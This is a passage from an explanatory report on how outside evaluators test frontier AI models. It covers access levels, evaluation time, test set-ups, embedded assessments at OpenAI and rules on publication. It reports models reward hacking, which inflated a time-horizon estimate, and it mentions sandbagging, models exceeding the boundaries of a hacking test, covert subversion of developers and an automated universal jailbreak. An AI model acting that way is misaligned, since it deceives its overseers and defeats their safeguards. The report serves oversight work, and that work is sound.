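Companies also let outsiders test models before release, mainly for dangerous abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that these evaluators are often restricted to black-box access. But the term covers more than it does in a query-only threat model. An evaluator with black-box access may be able to:

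- read the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary callers usually can't see
- query a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests
- turn off the filters that check prompts and replies
- query checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training

All of this is still sending inputs and reading outputs, but the results can differ greatly. For example, an evaluator might send 1,000 dangerous questions to three versions of a model.

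| Version queried | Useful answers |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, filters off | 800 |
| Released model, filters off | 100 |
| Released model, filters on | 5 |

A public caller sees only the last row and can't tell whether the rate of useful answers is low because the model has very little knowledge or because its protections work well. The evaluator can see that refusal training removes seven-eighths of the useful answers and that the filters stop 95% of the rest. If someone finds a way around the filters, the rate will rise from 0.5% to 10%. If someone steals the weights and trains away the refusals, it could approach 80%.

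An evaluator's report that says only "black-box testing" therefore leaves out what readers most need to know. The other labels are just as unreliable. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Listing what the evaluator could do would avoid this problem.

Testing models with lowered safeguards has its own dangers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a hacking test. It blamed a combination of the test configurations, the controls around them and the models' growing abilities. It added that some of these tests deliberately lower safeguards, so they don't show how its public models ordinarily behave.

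### Three access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. They propose three levels of access to fill this gap.

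| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Proposed match in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

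The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. A company and its evaluators could also disagree about whether an update is minor, and therefore about which level a model needs.

Even AL1 gives evaluators more than a public caller has. Its "minimal" information includes the system prompt, the tools the model can use, the subjects left out of its training data, and lists of its safety measures and known vulnerabilities. It also includes simple assurances about the company's own tests. For instance, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. In the terms used here, AL1 combines queries with some outside-the-box access.

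At the higher levels of access, an evaluator might see how accurate the filters are, then the full internal test reports and the filters themselves. This information helps an evaluator decide where to look, and some failures are very hard to find without it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it could help an attacker if it leaked. They suggest keeping the weights on the company's servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts, as companies in other industries do with auditors. They also suggest a liaison officer and standard terms, because these measures take staff time and each evaluation would otherwise need a new negotiation.

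### How much time evaluators get

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but evaluators often get much less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues report less than a week in one passage and one week in another.

A week is plenty of time to send prompts, but the rest of the work takes longer. At 60 queries a minute, five days of continuous querying would allow 432,000 queries, 43 times as many as in the example campaign. Reading the campaign's 3,300 flagged replies would take one person 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, not counting the time to repeat prompts and look for the conditions that trigger a failure.

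Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with one to three weeks can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. If a short evaluation finds no failures, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has none that take skill to find, however many queries the evaluators used.

A longer evaluation has a drawback too. The company may keep changing the model, so evaluators who start 20 business days before release may test a different version from the one the public gets. An upper bound from the earlier version may not apply to the released one, so the evaluators would need to repeat at least part of the test on the released version.

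### Matching the set-up to the claim

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI argues that a test's set-up should depend on the claim the test is meant to support, and it distinguishes three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Recommended set-up | How the wrong set-up misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do this task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | A weak harness makes the system look less able than it is |
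| Safeguards: the protections withstand this attacker | The strongest credible attack within that attacker's budget | Simple prompts make the protections look too strong, and an unrealistic budget makes them look too weak |
| Comparison: system A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | A difference between harnesses looks like a difference between systems |

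The harness can determine whether a model shows a capability at all. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant information as a long task goes on. An evaluator who sent the same model single prompts might have concluded that it couldn't do the work.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 shows how much a claim about safeguards depends on the attacker's tools. Its experts found a universal jailbreak and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied it automatically throughout long conversations. The jailbreak got the model to give forbidden replies across the set of malicious requests OpenAI supplied. Testing one hand-written prompt at a time would have supported only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist simple prompting.

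Comparisons, by contrast, need the same set-up throughout, even if it doesn't suit every model perfectly. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it disclosed the change and tested models again with the new set-up. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding agents. That would be convenient, but one developer's harness may suit that developer's models best, which is a good reason to use several.

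A query-only threat model fits a safeguard claim best, since it describes a particular attacker and budget. It fits a capability claim poorly if "query-only" means one prompt and one reply. The example campaign could support a comparison if its tester sent the same 10,000 prompts to two models. The campaign's main purpose, discovering unknown kinds of failure, doesn't fit any of the three claims. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, or for what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Many of the failures a broad search looks for are such tendencies.

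Whatever the claim, OpenAI wants evaluators to check for five problems that can distort a score:

- reward hacking, in which the model gets credit through a shortcut
- refusals that hide an ability
- contamination, in which the model has seen the answers or can look them up
- broken tasks, such as one with a missing file
- sandbagging

These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take people that long with a given reliability. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The reviewers had to examine how the model got its answers, because the scores alone didn't reveal the reward hacking.

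### Testing before the model is finished

Testing a model shortly before release is too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems that arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The paper's third concern is evaluation awareness.

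More queries to the finished model can't address the first two concerns. But Apollo Research benefits if companies accept its argument, because it offers the kind of evaluation it recommends.

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made that promise on 12 September.

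Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these priorities rest on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. The argument must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Queries can contribute evidence on the first question but reveal little about the other two.

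OpenAI also wants assessors to test its safeguards with grey-box access. They would check whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop a model from giving real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is closer to the work of a query-only attacker, though the assessors would know more about the system.

### The November 2026 agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would assess its models from the inside. The table describes the first phase of each assessment.

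| Assessor | What it will assess | What it will work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, which it will help monitor and debug | The model's internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
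| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety-case documents |

Assessors will still send queries. METR can sample from the checkpoints, and Transluce can run some of its own tests. They can also search existing transcripts. If a model misbehaved once during millions of training tasks, a search might find it, while 10,000 new prompts would almost certainly not reproduce it.

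The arrangements vary in length and purpose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

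Mowshowitz acknowledges that the four organisations are capable and that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The dispute is about whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing," and that none can read the company's internal messages.

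Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on an approved list.

The disagreement grew sharper in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

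The scope matters because Apollo set out to assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If Meinke is right, the evidence might be relevant to the first claim for one model, but it could hardly settle the third. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is accurate, though Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the limits of its work.

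### Who decides what the public learns

An independent tester who queries a public model can usually decide what to publish, but the company may close the tester's account if it offers no safe harbour. An assessor embedded in the company has better evidence but must accept restrictions on using it.

Apollo Research plans two public reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

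Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions, and will state what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

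The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it finds nothing alarming in the released models but serious deception in an unreleased one. The public report could describe only the reassuring results. The committee would know about the problem, but readers couldn't tell this report from one written after every model did well.

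Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, because a working jailbreak or a precise account of a filter's weak points could help attackers. For this reason, OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix a flaw before an assessor publishes it. But a report can say that a flaw exists and how severe it is without explaining how to exploit it, which is usually safer. Confidentiality is harder to justify if it hides how much an assessor was able to test.

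Some evaluators avoid these negotiations by testing a model after its release. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels METR's evaluations of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships, and labels its evaluations of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as having "no company involvement". METR accepts access and free tokens from companies for this work, but no payment. Testing without the company protects an evaluator's freedom to publish, but the evaluator loses the chance to influence the release.

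### Testing by governments

Governments test models too, though mostly with the developer's consent. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. A voluntary agreement can give an agency early access, but the agency has no legal right to that access if the company withdraws.

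US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. They measured its abilities in a few areas and called the results a partial assessment at one point in time. They said that judging the risk would require other evidence.

Government testers can also run out of time or access before the final version is ready. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute needed six hours of expert work to find its universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But the institute couldn't properly test that configuration.

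Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word for the model's safety, which fairly describes the evidence for the repair at launch. To check the repair, the institute would mainly have needed to query the final system with its safeguards on and adapt the attack to the changes. The weights and training data would not have been essential, so query access to the right version can sometimes be more useful than deep access to an earlier one.

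OpenAI reports in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that work with the two agencies led to concrete improvements in its systems. Finding a flaw before release is useful even if nobody verifies the repair, but a report should list finding the flaw and verifying the repair separately.

US state law has so far focused more on disclosure than on evaluators' access. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a minimum level of model access for those evaluators. A company could comply by reporting an evaluation that lasted a few days and used only queries, so the details of the report are important.

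### What a report should state

OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports describe the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and the checks for misleading results. A report on a query-only campaign also needs to describe the prompt distribution and the judge.

The tester in the example campaign could cover most of this in a short paragraph of the report. They might describe the generator and state that they used the public API at the default settings, with all safeguards on. They would give the dates, the model name the API returned, the number of service errors, and the money and working hours spent. They would report how many real failures the judge missed alongside the 450 confirmed failures and the upper bound on leaked home addresses. They would also state that they didn't try long conversations, tools or adaptive attacks.

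| Point | What fits a query-only threat model | What doesn't fit | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Broad product red teaming, and tests of safeguards against outside attackers | Checking a safety case, or whether staff followed procedures | The claim being tested, and which harms the testers looked for |
| Access | Sending prompts and reading replies | Raw reasoning that the public can't see, helpful-only models, checkpoints, internals, staff interviews | Every permission and piece of inside information, and any request the company refused |
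| Time and budget | A fixed number of queries, tokens or dollars | Months on site, or searches of existing training records | Dates, queries, attempts per prompt, tokens, cost, working hours, and whether results were still improving |
| Target and safeguards | The public system, with its filters on | A model with lowered safeguards, or an earlier version | The version, system prompt if known, settings, harness and tools, which safeguards were on, and whether anyone tested the final version |
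| Judging | Verdicts based on replies | Verdicts that also use reasoning or activations | The failure rule, the judge's errors, and checks for refusals, reward hacking, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging |
| Publication | Findings that an independent tester can release | Findings subject to redaction, or about internal models | Who paid, who could request changes, what was withheld, and how that affects the conclusions |
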